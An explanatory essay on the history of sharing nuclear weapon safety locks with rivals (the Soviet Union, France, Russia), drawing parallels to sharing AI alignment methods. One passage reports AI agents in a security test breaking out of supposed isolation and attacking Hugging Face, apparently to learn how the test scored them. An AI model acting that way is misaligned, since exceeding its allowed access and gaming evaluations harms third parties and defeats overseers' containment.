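# Sharing safety technology with strategic rivals, from nuclear weapon locks to alignment research

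## What are nuclear weapon locks, and why would a state want its rival to have them?

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that keeps anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States began fitting PALs to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s, and around the same time it added other devices that make an accidental explosion less likely. American officials could not be sure how well other nuclear states guarded their weapons, so several times they had to decide whether to help. They told the Soviet Union about American locks, guided French weapon engineers, and worked with Russia after the Cold War, but they did not give advanced locks to China or Pakistan.

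These decisions were hard because a safety device usually sits inside the weapon it protects, so an engineer who explains the device may also reveal something about the weapon. Companies and governments that build artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar decision, since some may learn how to keep an AI system under control before their competitors do. By early December 2026 the United States and China had said they would exchange practices for testing advanced models.

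### Accidents and unauthorised use

A nuclear weapon can go off against its owner's wishes in two ways. One is an accident, such as a bomber crash, a truck fire or a dropped warhead. The other is unauthorised use, in which a disturbed sergeant, a commander under attack, an ally's troops or a thief might deliberately set off the weapon without an order from the person entitled to give one.

Specialists call protection against accidents nuclear safety, and protection against theft and unauthorised use nuclear security. PALs belong to security, though American official usage is not entirely consistent. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, uses "safety" to cover unauthorised acts as well as accidents, but engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops the arming and safety components of American weapons, have deliberately kept the two kinds of hardware separate.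 The distinction matters in practice because a coded lock gives no protection if a fire reaches the explosives in a warhead, and fire-resistant explosives do not stop someone who has the code.

Accidents happened in the years when American bombers flew on alert with live weapons aboard. Stevens (2001), who spent much of his career at Sandia working on weapon safety, security and use control (S2C), describes one in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*. In January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs separated from the aircraft as it broke up. One came down under its parachute with little damage. The other fell free and broke apart on impact. Neither exploded, and five of the eight crew survived.

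American designers must now keep the chance that a weapon detonates prematurely in ordinary handling to no more than one in a billion over its lifetime. In a credible accident, such as a crash or a fire aboard a ship, the chance must be no more than one in a million. An explosion counts as nuclear for this purpose if fission or fusion releases more energy than four pounds of TNT.

### Always and never

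According to the Department of Defense, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and must never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason. A government could easily prevent unwanted explosions by leaving its weapons in pieces, but then they would not be ready to use. People who write about nuclear weapons call this the always/never dilemma.

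The two requirements conflict. Any switch that must close before a weapon can fire may fail to close. A soldier without the code cannot fire the weapon on his own, but he also cannot fire it in a war if the message carrying the code never reaches him. The Department says reliability is about what must work and safety is about how things fail, so its safety designs rely on passive features, which protect the weapon even if no one intervenes.

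Stevens argues that safety devices and locks conflict over timing. Both are open switches in the circuit that arms the warhead, but a safety device should close as late as possible, once the weapon is irrevocably on its way, while a lock should close as soon as practicable after the order arrives, so that the unit is ready to act. He gives the example of ageing F-4 fighters on alert for NATO, the Western military alliance. They carried a new bomb with a safety switch that closed only on a distinctive electrical signal, which the aircraft could not send in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send the signal on the ground when they entered the PAL code. The Air Force preferred to take the switch out of use when crews loaded the bomb, which left the aircraft on peacetime alert without one of their two protections against accidental detonation.

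Officials had often put readiness first in such arguments before. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a study for the Secretary of Defense, describes how the United States first kept its atomic bombs in civilian custody and rigidly defended that rule, then relaxed it "with surprising speed" as operational needs and the Soviet threat grew. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, similarly doubted that any one device could improve both the safety and the readiness of the weapons in Europe. They thought the weapons were safe enough, given what the forces had to do with them.

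### Why Kennedy ordered the locks

By 1960 the United States was placing nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe, on the understanding that Americans would keep custody of them until war came. The State Department had trusted this arrangement because American guards held the weapons in storage bunkers. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, explains in a summary reprinted by OpEdNews that newer tactical weapons undermined the arrangement. Short-range missiles, air-to-air weapons and the small Davy Crockett were much less useful militarily if troops had to fetch them from a separate store.

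The American nuclear weapon lock came out of work to prevent accidents. Sandia's engineers were adding devices to warheads that sensed the motions of a real flight and blocked arming in a warehouse or on a truck. Demolition charges never fly, so they needed something else. An engineer named Don Wilkes had invented a switch that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at the Los Alamos laboratory, heard about the new component in a routine Sandia briefing, and Stevens traces the lock to that briefing. Soon afterward, in December 1960, Agnew was scientific adviser to members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy when they toured the European bases and worried about custody of the weapons. He saw that a switch that required a coded signal could also control who was able to use a weapon.

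Three committees then studied the idea. Some of the officials and officers involved thought guards were enough. General Earl Partridge's group found that weapons under American control were adequately protected, but urged steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to other countries' forces, according to the same OpEdNews reprint. The armed services also objected to Sandia's name for the device, Prescribed Action Link, and insisted on "Permissive" instead of "Prescribed" because it sounded less like an instruction from civilians.

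President John F. Kennedy took the matter more seriously than his generals did. He wondered whether American control over the weapons assigned to allies met legal requirements, and he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more weapons to allies until they had plans for locks. The National Security Archive sums up the two fears behind the locks as "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" and "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One".

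Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, gave him the technical options on 29 May 1962, in a memorandum attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner listed four things a lock might be for, in rising order of difficulty:

1. to stop one psychotic individual;
2. to meet the legal and political requirement of American control;
3. to prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without orders, in a crisis or in battle;
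4. to make a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had seized it by force.

He thought the first locks would probably be decisive against a lone individual and would deter troops from acting on their own. Without further development, they could not fully deal with forcible seizure, the most determined form of one of the threats that had prompted them.

Wiesner also addressed the worry that a locked weapon might not work when needed. He wrote that the locks were simple enough not to make the weapons less reliable. The risk he saw was that the combination might not arrive, which he called a problem of communication and management. If the president grew anxious about this, he could release the combination to the American custodians in the field, which would restore the situation that existed before the locks.

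Kennedy had five options for fitting the locks. The smallest covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert, and engineers could finish it by June 1963. He chose the largest, which covered every weapon committed to NATO, including those for American forces, those based in Britain and those for carrier aircraft in European waters, and would take until August 1964. In his order of 6 June 1962, National Security Action Memorandum 160, he also told the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons, to start urgent research on better locks. According to Stevens, the work came with $23 million in extra funding.

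In March 1963 the US government gave permissive action links (PALs) for NATO the highest national priority (National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963). It moved more slowly on weapons at home. That August, officials postponed a decision on locks for Minuteman, the long-range missile based in the United States, until they had a feasibility report (Department of Defense, *Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963).

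### From a coded switch to a lock inside the warhead

Engineers later called the early electromechanical lock Category A. It took a single four-digit code, and soldiers had to operate it on the ground before they could commit the weapon to a target. The Atomic Energy Commission proposed mechanical combination locks as a stopgap for some bombs, short-range missiles and artillery shells that could not easily take it. Category B worked with a controller in the aircraft's cockpit. Category D used longer codes and accepted several of them, so commanders could unlock some weapons and leave others locked.

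Category F, the most advanced type in public accounts, uses an even longer code and allows only a limited number of wrong entries. Designers build it into the warhead's electrical system from the start. Wiesner recommended something similar in 1962, when he asked for an electronic lock inside the electronics of all future weapons so that the option would always exist. Building the lock into the warhead limits what a state can share, because an outsider can fit a combination lock over a socket without knowing much about the bomb but would need to know the warhead's circuits to design a Category F lock for it.

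PALs guard against unauthorized use, and American designers rely on other devices to prevent accidents. An environmental sensing device blocks arming unless the weapon has experienced the conditions of a real delivery, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. Sandia ran a hurried programme between 1959 and 1961 to put these devices into warheads for Europe, and its own project teams resented having a component forced on their designs. The engineers' nickname for the devices, "goof-proofers", also caused offence, and Stevens heard that someone told a Sandia manager that the Air Force had no goof-off personnel.

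Modern American weapons take this idea further by enclosing the parts that set off the warhead in a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. The firing signal must pass through two independent switches. One responds to a signal that a person must enter, and the other typically responds to the correct flight path. Next to these strong switches, designers put deliberately weak parts that the weapon needs in order to work and that fail early in a fire or crash. An accident severe enough to defeat the barrier should therefore already have disabled the weapon.

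Insensitive high explosive protects against a different danger. A nuclear warhead contains ordinary explosive, which a fire or hard impact can set off, scattering plutonium even without a nuclear explosion. Insensitive types are much harder to set off by shock or heat, but they are heavier and bulkier for the same job. The Department of Defense accepts that some weapons could not meet their military requirements if they used them.

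### Seatbelts and automatic brakes

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses two car devices to illustrate the difference between simple and complex safety technologies. A seatbelt is simple because a manufacturer who has seen one understands what it does and can make a passable copy. Automatic emergency braking is complex because it depends on sensors, on software that can tell a pedestrian from a shadow, and on how both fit the brakes of a particular model. A rival could read a full description and still be far from building a system that works.

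Much of what a reader of such a description still needs to build a working system is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by working together and that written instructions leave out. Ding argues that differences in how much tacit knowledge a technology requires partly explain why the United States helped some rivals and not others. Like the seatbelt, the basic idea of a coded lock requires little of it, as does the rule that nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, while a Category F lock requires a great deal.

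Sandia's history suggests that the border is not so clear, because even a device that works on a simple principle can be hard to make. The main sensing device of 1959–1961 was in essence a small piston that moved in a cylinder when the missile changed speed. Stevens recalls that the piston's diameter had to be right to within 20 millionths of an inch. Sandia doubted that American industry could produce such parts in quantity, and a Sandia engineer invented the clean room during the wider manufacturing effort. Stevens credits a commercial supplier with saving the programme by adapting his own private process for coating moving parts to control friction. A foreign engineer would not have learned any of this from a drawing of the device.

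The early PALs needed similar attention after delivery. Sandia sent Don Cotter and Leon Smith to Europe to help officers work out how to manage and release the codes. When the batteries and chargers began to fail, two more engineers followed, worked with the soldiers to fix problems, and passed what they learned back to the designers. This support required people in the field even though the laboratory and the forces were both American and had no secrets to protect from each other.

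### Why help a rival?

The requirement that a nuclear weapon always work when its use is authorised serves the state that owns it, while the requirement that it never go off otherwise serves everybody. That includes the state's enemies, who are the likely target of a missile launched by a rogue officer. The U.S. Air Force warns its personnel in its doctrine that accidental or unauthorised use might lead to war.

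An accidental explosion on the ground could have the same result. Suppose a warhead explodes by accident at an air base in state A. A's leaders know that a nuclear explosion has destroyed the base, but not yet why. Their hostile neighbour, B, has missiles that can arrive in minutes, and A's communications may be in disorder. If A's leaders conclude that B has attacked, they may strike back, and B would suffer because of a fault in A's weapon. B would have been safer if A's warhead had contained a switch that prevented the accidental explosion.

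In January 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed on the ice near Thule, Greenland. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and spread plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. The nearby base housed one of the radars meant to warn the United States of a Soviet missile attack. A nuclear explosion would have knocked out the radar much as an attack would, so the Soviet Union had a strong interest in how well the safety features on American weapons worked.

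Agnew helped create the PAL to keep American weapons out of allied hands, and he came to think that the United States should give the technology to any state that acquired the bomb, whether or not it was an ally. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he told *The New York Times* in 2007. American officials had acted on a weaker form of this idea in the 1960s, when they told Moscow about their locks.

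The argument is uncertain because no accident has yet produced a nuclear explosion. Nobody knows how likely leaders are to mistake one for an attack, and they might well wait if there were a single blast and no other missiles on the radar. Sharing locks may also reveal information about warhead design, or make the receiving state confident enough to spread its weapons among more units. The receiving state has its own doubts, because a lock could prevent its leaders from using their weapon, and a rival's engineers would know how it works. Agnew's position is strongest where the device is simple enough to explain without describing a warhead, and where the other side would have kept its weapons on alert anyway.

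### The same problem in artificial intelligence

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. It is difficult partly because developers train systems on things they can measure, such as test scores, and a system can learn to score well in ways nobody wanted. When a system only writes text, the damage may be limited to its readers. But developers now also build agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, and a badly aligned agent can do harm well beyond the company that made it.

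In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the computer-security skills of its AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they appeared mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scoring them. OpenAI had believed the agents were isolated, so its containment failed as well as its alignment, and better containment alone might have prevented the break-in. Either way, a weakness in OpenAI's systems harmed Hugging Face.

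*The IAEA Solution*, a theoretical paper on technology races named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, starts from the observation that a new technology such as AI often benefits whoever deploys it while spreading the risks widely. In its model, rivals can sometimes lower the risk by agreeing that the one behind will give up one kind of technology and the leader will share other discoveries in return. An AI company that finds a reliable way to stop agents from behaving as OpenAI's did would have a selfish reason to tell its competitors, since it could be the next Hugging Face. It would also have a commercial reason to keep the method secret, because customers will pay more for an agent they can trust.

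## What did the United States tell the Soviet Union about its weapon locks?

Between 1961 and 1963 American officials let the Soviet Union know that the United States was putting coded locks on nuclear weapons, and why. They used a magazine article, a public speech, a scientists' conference and a private meeting. They explained the idea of a lock but did not supply a device or a design.

### Warnings before the crisis

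American strategists were already worried about accidental war before weapon locks existed. In his December 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the Harvard economist Thomas Schelling called for strategic forces that would not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory when the lights start flashing". His main remedy was a force that could survive an attack, because leaders who know their missiles will survive can wait before firing. But protecting American missiles would not have stopped a Soviet officer from launching a missile on his own authority.

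In 1961 the *Saturday Evening Post*, a popular weekly magazine, published an article about American precautions against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, written with help from the Pentagon. It came too early to describe a working system, since Kennedy did not order locks for all of NATO's weapons until June 1962. Soviet readers could at least learn from it that the American government took the problem seriously. Anyone at the Soviet embassy could buy the magazine, and neither government had to propose or accept anything. But Soviet officials had little reason to treat the article as a message to them, since it might just as well have been meant to reassure the American public.

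### The Cuban Missile Crisis

Until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the Americans who worked on locks were thinking mainly about American weapons, especially those within reach of allied troops. The crisis gave them a reason to think about Soviet weapons too. The Soviet Union had sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, thousands of miles away, where their commander might lose contact with his superiors and the host government had its own aims. The United States had a similar problem in Turkey, where its Jupiter missiles did not yet have locks. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission.

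On 27 October Soviet troops shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over Cuba. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, explains that their rules allowed them to fire at American aircraft only if the aircraft were attacking. Nobody in Moscow was sure at first what had happened, and Khrushchev wrongly believed that Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, had ordered the shot. If Khrushchev could not tell who on his own side had ordered the firing of an anti-aircraft missile, officials in Washington would have had even less chance of telling whether Moscow or a single officer had ordered a nuclear launch.

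American officials knew little at the time about how close the Soviet Union had come to loosening its controls. Much of the evidence emerged only in the 1990s, from Russian publications and veterans. It shows that Khrushchev at first seriously considered giving Castro command of the Soviet forces in Cuba, including short-range missiles and bombers that could carry nuclear weapons, but decided against it. On 26 October Castro sent Khrushchev a secret cable urging a nuclear strike on the United States if American forces invaded.

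In September, officials in Moscow drafted an order that would have let the Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliev, use tactical nuclear missiles against an invasion if he lost contact with Moscow and had no other defence left. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovskii, did not sign it, and during the crisis he cabled Pliev twice to forbid any use of nuclear weapons without explicit permission. Pliev still asked on 26 October to move warheads closer to their missiles and to prepare the tactical missiles for launch, but Moscow refused both requests.

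The rules therefore held, but Kramer points out that the weapons in Cuba had no technical safeguards to enforce them. To break the rules, Pliev would have needed only the cooperation of troops all along the chain of command. Colonel Nikolai Beloborodov, who ran the store that held the warheads, said in 1992 that his officers also needed special codes before anyone could use one. The Soviet army thus already used codes to give permission, but someone determined to disobey could ignore them, whereas the American lock made the weapon itself depend on the code.

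### McNaughton's speech

John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, did more than any other American to carry this idea to Soviet officials. He had dealt with arms control before the crisis. The US Senate Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee's *Arms Control and Disarmament* (1962), the record of a hearing that September, lists him as accompanying Paul Nitze, the assistant secretary for international security affairs.

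In December 1962, about two months after the crisis, McNaughton gave a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan, that described American measures against unauthorised use, including the locks. Soviet officials might have missed a lawyer's speech at a Midwestern university or taken it for talk among Americans. But American diplomats pointed it out to their Soviet counterparts, who could then assume that the American government wanted them to read it.

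A public speech also kept McNaughton from saying anything that would help an engineer design a warhead, because every other government could read it. And it spared Soviet officials from admitting that their own controls needed improving, as they would have done by accepting a formal offer of help.

### Talks in 1963 and a film

The contacts became more direct in 1963, when Americans discussed control of nuclear weapons with Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conference, one of a series of private meetings that had brought together scientists from both blocs since 1957. Soviet participants could take ideas home without either government making a proposal. McNaughton also met Soviet officials in Chicago that year and could speak as a senior member of the Defense Department.

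Americans reportedly also shared a film about the two-man rule, which forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. Each of the two people present must know the job well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule needs no equipment, so a Soviet unit could have adopted it by changing its orders. It protects well against the lone disturbed soldier who had worried Kennedy's advisers, but much less well against a commander whose officers agree with him, which would have been the danger in Cuba if Pliev had decided to act.

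The locks the Americans were describing were far from finished. The Department of Defense had still not decided about Minuteman that August, so McNaughton could not truthfully have told a Soviet official in 1963 that the United States had locked the long-range missiles aimed at his country.

The evidence for these contacts is uneven. The magazine article and the speech were public, so historians can read them. The conversations are harder to reconstruct, and parts of the story rest on what participants told interviewers decades later. The evidence for the film is also less certain. Historians can more easily establish that the talks at Pugwash and in Chicago happened than how much detail the Americans gave.

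Testimony about Cuba shows how unreliable recollections can be decades later. Anatolii Gribkov, a Soviet general who published an account of the deployment, claimed in early 1994 that Pliev had ordered warheads out of storage during the crisis, but he told Kramer that September that he could not be certain. The day before, Beloborodov, who was in charge of the warheads, had told Kramer that none had left storage and that none could have left without his knowledge. There is no such doubt about what Moscow ordered, because Malinovskii's cables survive.

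### Objections inside the American government

Some American officials opposed telling the Soviets about the locks because a Soviet leadership sure of its controls might put its missiles on full alert. This was an early form of the argument that safety measures can make a rival bolder, and it had some basis in Soviet practice. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* reports that during the Cuban crisis American strategic forces went to DEFCON 2, one step below a general war posture, while the Soviet Union raised its alert less. Soviet forces also kept tactical warheads apart from their missiles, in Cuba and Eastern Europe, to guard against unauthorised use.

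Keeping Soviet warheads apart from their missiles made the weapons slower to use. If Moscow came to trust a lock instead, it could leave the warheads on the missiles, and an American president might have less warning of an attack. Officials who raised this objection were asking the United States to accept a greater risk of unauthorised use in return for a Soviet force that was less ready to fire.

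The objection is weak in a crisis, because a government that is frightened enough can end the separation. Pliev asked to move his warheads nearer to their missiles because he expected an invasion. If Moscow had agreed, the weapons would have lost part of their only physical protection when his officers were most likely to overreact. A lock would have kept working after the warheads moved. The objection is stronger in ordinary times, when a state that trusts its locks might keep more weapons ready than it otherwise would.

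Officials also feared that the American public would think the government was giving nuclear secrets to the enemy. The fear was reasonable, because few voters could have been expected to distinguish between telling the Soviet Union that a lock existed and showing it how to build a warhead. This helps explain why a public speech suited the government better than a package of documents. If critics accused McNaughton of passing secrets, he could point out that he had given the same information to an audience in Michigan.

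### Why the idea was enough

Schelling later remarked that the mechanics of the locks were quite simple. On this view, Soviet engineers could work out the rest just from hearing that a weapon could carry a coded switch. Jeffrey Ding agrees about the basic idea but not about the later locks inside the warhead.

American engineers were meanwhile working on the harder problem of stopping a thief from bypassing a simple lock by cutting a wire. In 1961 scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California set out to design a weapon that would become useless if anyone tampered with its lock, and by 1964 they had shown that the approach would work. McNaughton's speech would not have helped a Soviet engineer build such a system.

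The simple version was still useful. In 1981, about twenty years after the first locks, roughly half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical ones. Even a lock that a skilled team could defeat in a few hours would stop a single officer in a panic, or delay a larger group until other troops arrived. The Soviet Union was at least as capable of making a combination lock as the United States.

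Sharing only the idea also avoided the problem of trust, because Soviet engineers could design the locks themselves. Soviet commanders would have had good reason to refuse an American-made lock, which might have contained a hidden way to disable their weapons. The Soviets also learned from the disclosures that American commanders, who had at first resisted the locks, were going to accept them. A Soviet official who wanted similar devices could have cited this to colleagues who thought locks would get in the way of fighting a war, although no known Soviet document records such an argument.

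### Did the Soviet Union fit locks?

Kramer, who gives the clearest dates, writes that the Soviet Union began putting electronic features to prevent unauthorised use into its strategic missiles in the second half of the 1960s, and that its tactical weapons had them by the early to mid-1970s. This only partly supports the usual claim that the Soviet Union had locks by the end of the 1960s. Work on the long-range missiles had started by then, but the short-range weapons, the kind that Pliev had wanted to prepare for launch in Cuba, may not have had locks until several years later.

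Kramer gives no source for these dates. Most of his evidence comes from East German, Czechoslovak, Polish and Hungarian archives, which cover Moscow's agreements with its allies well but are very unlikely to show how Soviet missiles were wired. His phrase for the devices is also broad. A feature that blocks a missile's launch does the same job as a PAL in many situations, but it does not protect a warhead that someone has removed from the missile.

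The other evidence is weaker. Kramer's notes on the crisis cite an article about the Soviet missile forces by V. F. Tolubko, one of their senior officers, published in the armed forces' newspaper, *Krasnaya zvezda*, on 19 November 1963. An article from 1963 cannot show what engineers fitted to missiles five years later, and a serving officer writing for the military press had good reason to present Soviet control as excellent. The American political scientist Stephen Meyer, who studied Soviet nuclear operations in the 1980s, is another source for the claim that Soviet weapons had locks by the end of the 1960s, but he was an outsider studying command arrangements that the Soviet Union still kept secret.

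Judging by these sources, the Soviet Union probably fitted some kind of electronic lock to some of its weapons within a decade of McNaughton's speech. The sources do not show how strong the locks were or how many weapons had them.

### Would the Soviet Union have done it anyway?

There are good reasons to think the Soviet Union would have sought technical safeguards even if McNaughton had never spoken. Kramer traces Soviet interest in them to the Cuban missile crisis, and American advice plays no part in his explanation. Soviet leaders had worried about unauthorised use before 1962, but thought that keeping warheads and missiles apart was enough. Castro's cable, Pliev's requests and the loss of the U-2 persuaded them otherwise.

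The Soviet Union also did not have the American problem of weapons in the hands of allied forces, because it kept its allies away from the warheads. In East Germany, special Soviet troops controlled about 16 storage sites, and the East German government had no say over where they were or what was in them. Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland signed secret agreements between 1965 and early 1967 that gave the Soviet Union the same exclusive control. Their armies had aircraft and missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, but the Soviet command would have taken these over before fitting any warheads.

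At a meeting in January 1965, Romania and Czechoslovakia argued that members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance, should have a direct say in the use of nuclear weapons on their soil. Romania repeated the demand the next year. Leonid Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev in 1964, refused, since keeping the allies out was simpler than designing a lock they could be trusted to share. Extra safeguards might have made some sharing possible, but they would have slowed the weapons down in war. Soviet planners also expected that some allied officials would hesitate to approve strikes, such as East Germans asked to approve strikes on West Germany.

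The Soviet Union also fitted its locks in a different order than one would expect if it were copying the United States. The Americans started with weapons for NATO, many of them short-range, and did not finish putting coded controls on their own bombers and strategic missiles until 1976 or 1977. If Kramer's dates are right, the Soviet Union began with its strategic missiles, while the United States still had many without such controls. The lessons of Cuba do not explain this order well either, because they applied most strongly to weapons abroad. Moscow may have seen locks on those weapons as less urgent because its own troops guarded the warheads in separate stores.

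None of this rules out American influence. The Soviet leadership became dissatisfied with its old precautions in the same months that American officials were explaining a new one, and it fitted locks a few years later. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis could have given Soviet leaders a motive, while the American example shortened the search for a solution or settled an argument among Soviet officers. But the timing also fits a Soviet programme that ignored the Americans completely. A paper from the Soviet General Staff or a missile design bureau that discussed McNaughton's speech would help settle the matter, but when Kramer wrote in 1995, the most important documents were in Moscow and historians still had poor access to them.

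## How did the United States help France and Russia without handing over warhead designs?

American officials told Moscow about weapon locks in the early 1960s but left Soviet engineers to build their own. More complicated safety equipment requires longer contact, because engineers need someone to ask when they run into trouble. The United States gave this kind of help to France in the 1970s and to Russia in the 1990s. France was an ally, so its case shows how to help without revealing a design, but is little evidence of willingness to help an enemy. Russia was no longer quite an enemy by the 1990s, but many officials in Washington still saw it as one.

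### Safety talks with France

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, limits what American officials may tell other governments about nuclear weapons. Information about how to design or make a weapon, called Restricted Data, is secret from the start, without anyone having to classify it. A related category, Formerly Restricted Data, mainly covers the military handling of weapons, including storage and safety. Despite its name, it is still secret, and the government needs a formal agreement before sharing it with an ally. Congress loosened the rules in 1958 to let Britain receive design information, but France did not benefit.

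For most of the 1960s, American leaders did not want to help France. Some feared that a French bomb would start an arms race in Western Europe or even a nuclear war, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, an account of declassified American documents. The French also broke off talks with Washington about nuclear safety that decade. President Richard Nixon reversed the American policy after he met French President Georges Pompidou in February 1970, and the French raised safety again the same year.

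In 1971 John Morse, a Defense Department official, argued for safety talks with France. The talks were easier to justify than help with missiles and advanced computers, which divided the government. American officials also expected to learn something about the French arsenal from the talks. That March, Nixon approved safety talks in one decision and limited help with existing French missiles in another. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, had told him that such steps would make a "political gesture to Paris" without a major change of nuclear policy.

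The administration first had to win over the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose members had worried in 1960 about custody of the weapons in Europe. Officials spent months cultivating its chairman, Senator John Pastore. The instructions for the talks, issued in November 1971, forbade the American side to share Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data, which included safety information. The Americans could therefore explain the principles of a PAL but not its details. One document suggests that officials had found a loophole for some of the details.

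The talks began in June 1972, and State Department officials concluded from them that the French were cautious about safety. On locks, the French were officially entitled to hear roughly what John McNaughton had told the Soviets ten years earlier, but in private and with the chance to ask questions. The two governments later widened the arrangement. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France* reports that in 1985 they amended a 1961 agreement so they could exchange some classified information about the safety, security and reliability of nuclear activities.

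### Negative guidance

The public learned about the wider programme in 1989, when the Princeton political scientist Richard Ullman published *The Covert French Connection* in the magazine *Foreign Policy*. He had interviewed more than 100 former officials. His best-known finding was that Americans had helped French weapon designers through what they called negative guidance. The French would describe what they were doing or planning, and the Americans would tell them whether they were heading in the right direction, without handing over any drawings or specifications.

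Kissinger discussed the idea with Robert Galley, the French defence minister, at a secret meeting in August 1973. Galley wanted help with the trigger of the French warhead, the small fission explosive that sets off the main fusion stage. Kissinger said the Americans could criticise the French work and say, "That's the wrong way." He believed this did not need Congress's consent, apparently because the Americans would not be handing over a design. Galley agreed that choosing between two ways of triggering a weapon was not Congress's business.

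The legal reasoning is doubtful, because an expert who says "no" has passed on information. Suppose French engineers have sixteen possible designs and don't know which is best. If each question splits the remaining designs in half, four yes-or-no answers will identify it. Without those answers, the engineers might have to build and test several designs, which could take years and a great deal of money. Negative guidance therefore keeps a design secret only if the other side could not have listed it among its candidates. It also helps engineers most when they are already close to the right design. John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief, called the French programme the "worst nuclear program in the world", while Ullman's sources thought it highly sophisticated. If Foster was right, a few hints would not have helped the French much.

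By 1975 some of Kissinger's staff shared the legal doubt, and his aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt was telling French officials that the Atomic Energy Act was a barrier even to indirect help of this kind. In August President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing complained that the cooperation was slow, and said of submarines and multiple warheads that "if you could tell more to our people negatively, it would help." That autumn the White House had still not approved negative guidance on the trigger.

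The documents therefore show that the French asked for negative guidance and that Kissinger liked the idea, but they don't show that the White House ever authorised it. Ullman's sources went further, and he thought the collaboration was probably most intense under President Jimmy Carter, whose decisions are mostly still secret. Ullman got some dates wrong. His sources said the help started in 1973, but *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr, 2011) reports that it began much earlier. After Ullman's article appeared, American officials insisted that the cooperation was entirely consistent with the Atomic Energy Act. The French Defence Ministry confirmed the technical help but denied that French forces depended on foreign technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989).

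Ullman's interviewees admitted that nobody really knew what American scientists said to French colleagues over lunch and dinner once they had permission to talk. This is a serious weakness of the method, because a government that can check which documents leave a laboratory can hardly check what its scientists hint at through words or gestures.

The trigger was also not a safety device. Galley wanted a smaller, lighter one so that France could build better missiles, and Kissinger wanted a stronger French force because he thought it would help the United States against the Soviet Union. Kissinger also used the help as leverage in his European diplomacy, telling colleagues he wanted to make Galley "drool" but give him nothing for a while. When the two governments quarrelled over the October 1973 Middle East war, Galley's new requests stalled, but the safety talks continued.

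Engineers could also use negative guidance for safety. An American engineer could warn a foreign colleague that his switch might close in a fire, without describing the American switch. But the colleague would have to show his own switch first, which an ally may accept more readily than an enemy would.

### Measuring each other's bombs

American and Soviet weapon scientists had to solve a similar disclosure problem in 1988, during the Cold War. Their governments had agreed in a 1974 treaty to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to verify compliance. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country let the other's scientists measure the power of a nuclear explosion at its test site, one in Nevada and the other at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan.

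One method used a cable buried close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads through the rock, and engineers can calculate the size of the explosion from how fast this happens. But the cable would also pick up an electromagnetic pulse from the bomb, and the Soviet scientists feared that the Americans could learn something secret from it. At first they could hardly explain their concern without revealing the secret.

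Evgeny Avrorin, of the weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk in the Urals, describes the solution in *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023). The scientists realised they did not need the high-frequency part of the pulse to measure the explosion, so they filtered it out. This let each side get its measurement while the Soviet side kept its secret. Avrorin says the most important result was a certain level of trust, and that the experiment shaped all the cooperation that followed.

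### Blankets, railcars and containers

In November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved, a Soviet delegation came to Washington to discuss nuclear assistance. Its leader, Viktor Mikhailov, soon became Russia's minister of atomic energy. Congress was then passing the Nunn-Lugar programme, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, which allowed the United States to pay for the safe transport, storage and dismantling of Soviet nuclear, chemical and other weapons. The need was urgent because Soviet warheads were spread across several newly independent states, and Russia had to bring them home.

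Much of the first equipment was simple. American suppliers provided armoured blankets to protect warhead containers from gunfire, secure railcars to carry them, and tools for emergency teams. The Americans could make a blanket without knowing what was inside the container, and a Russian engineer would learn nothing about American warheads from it.

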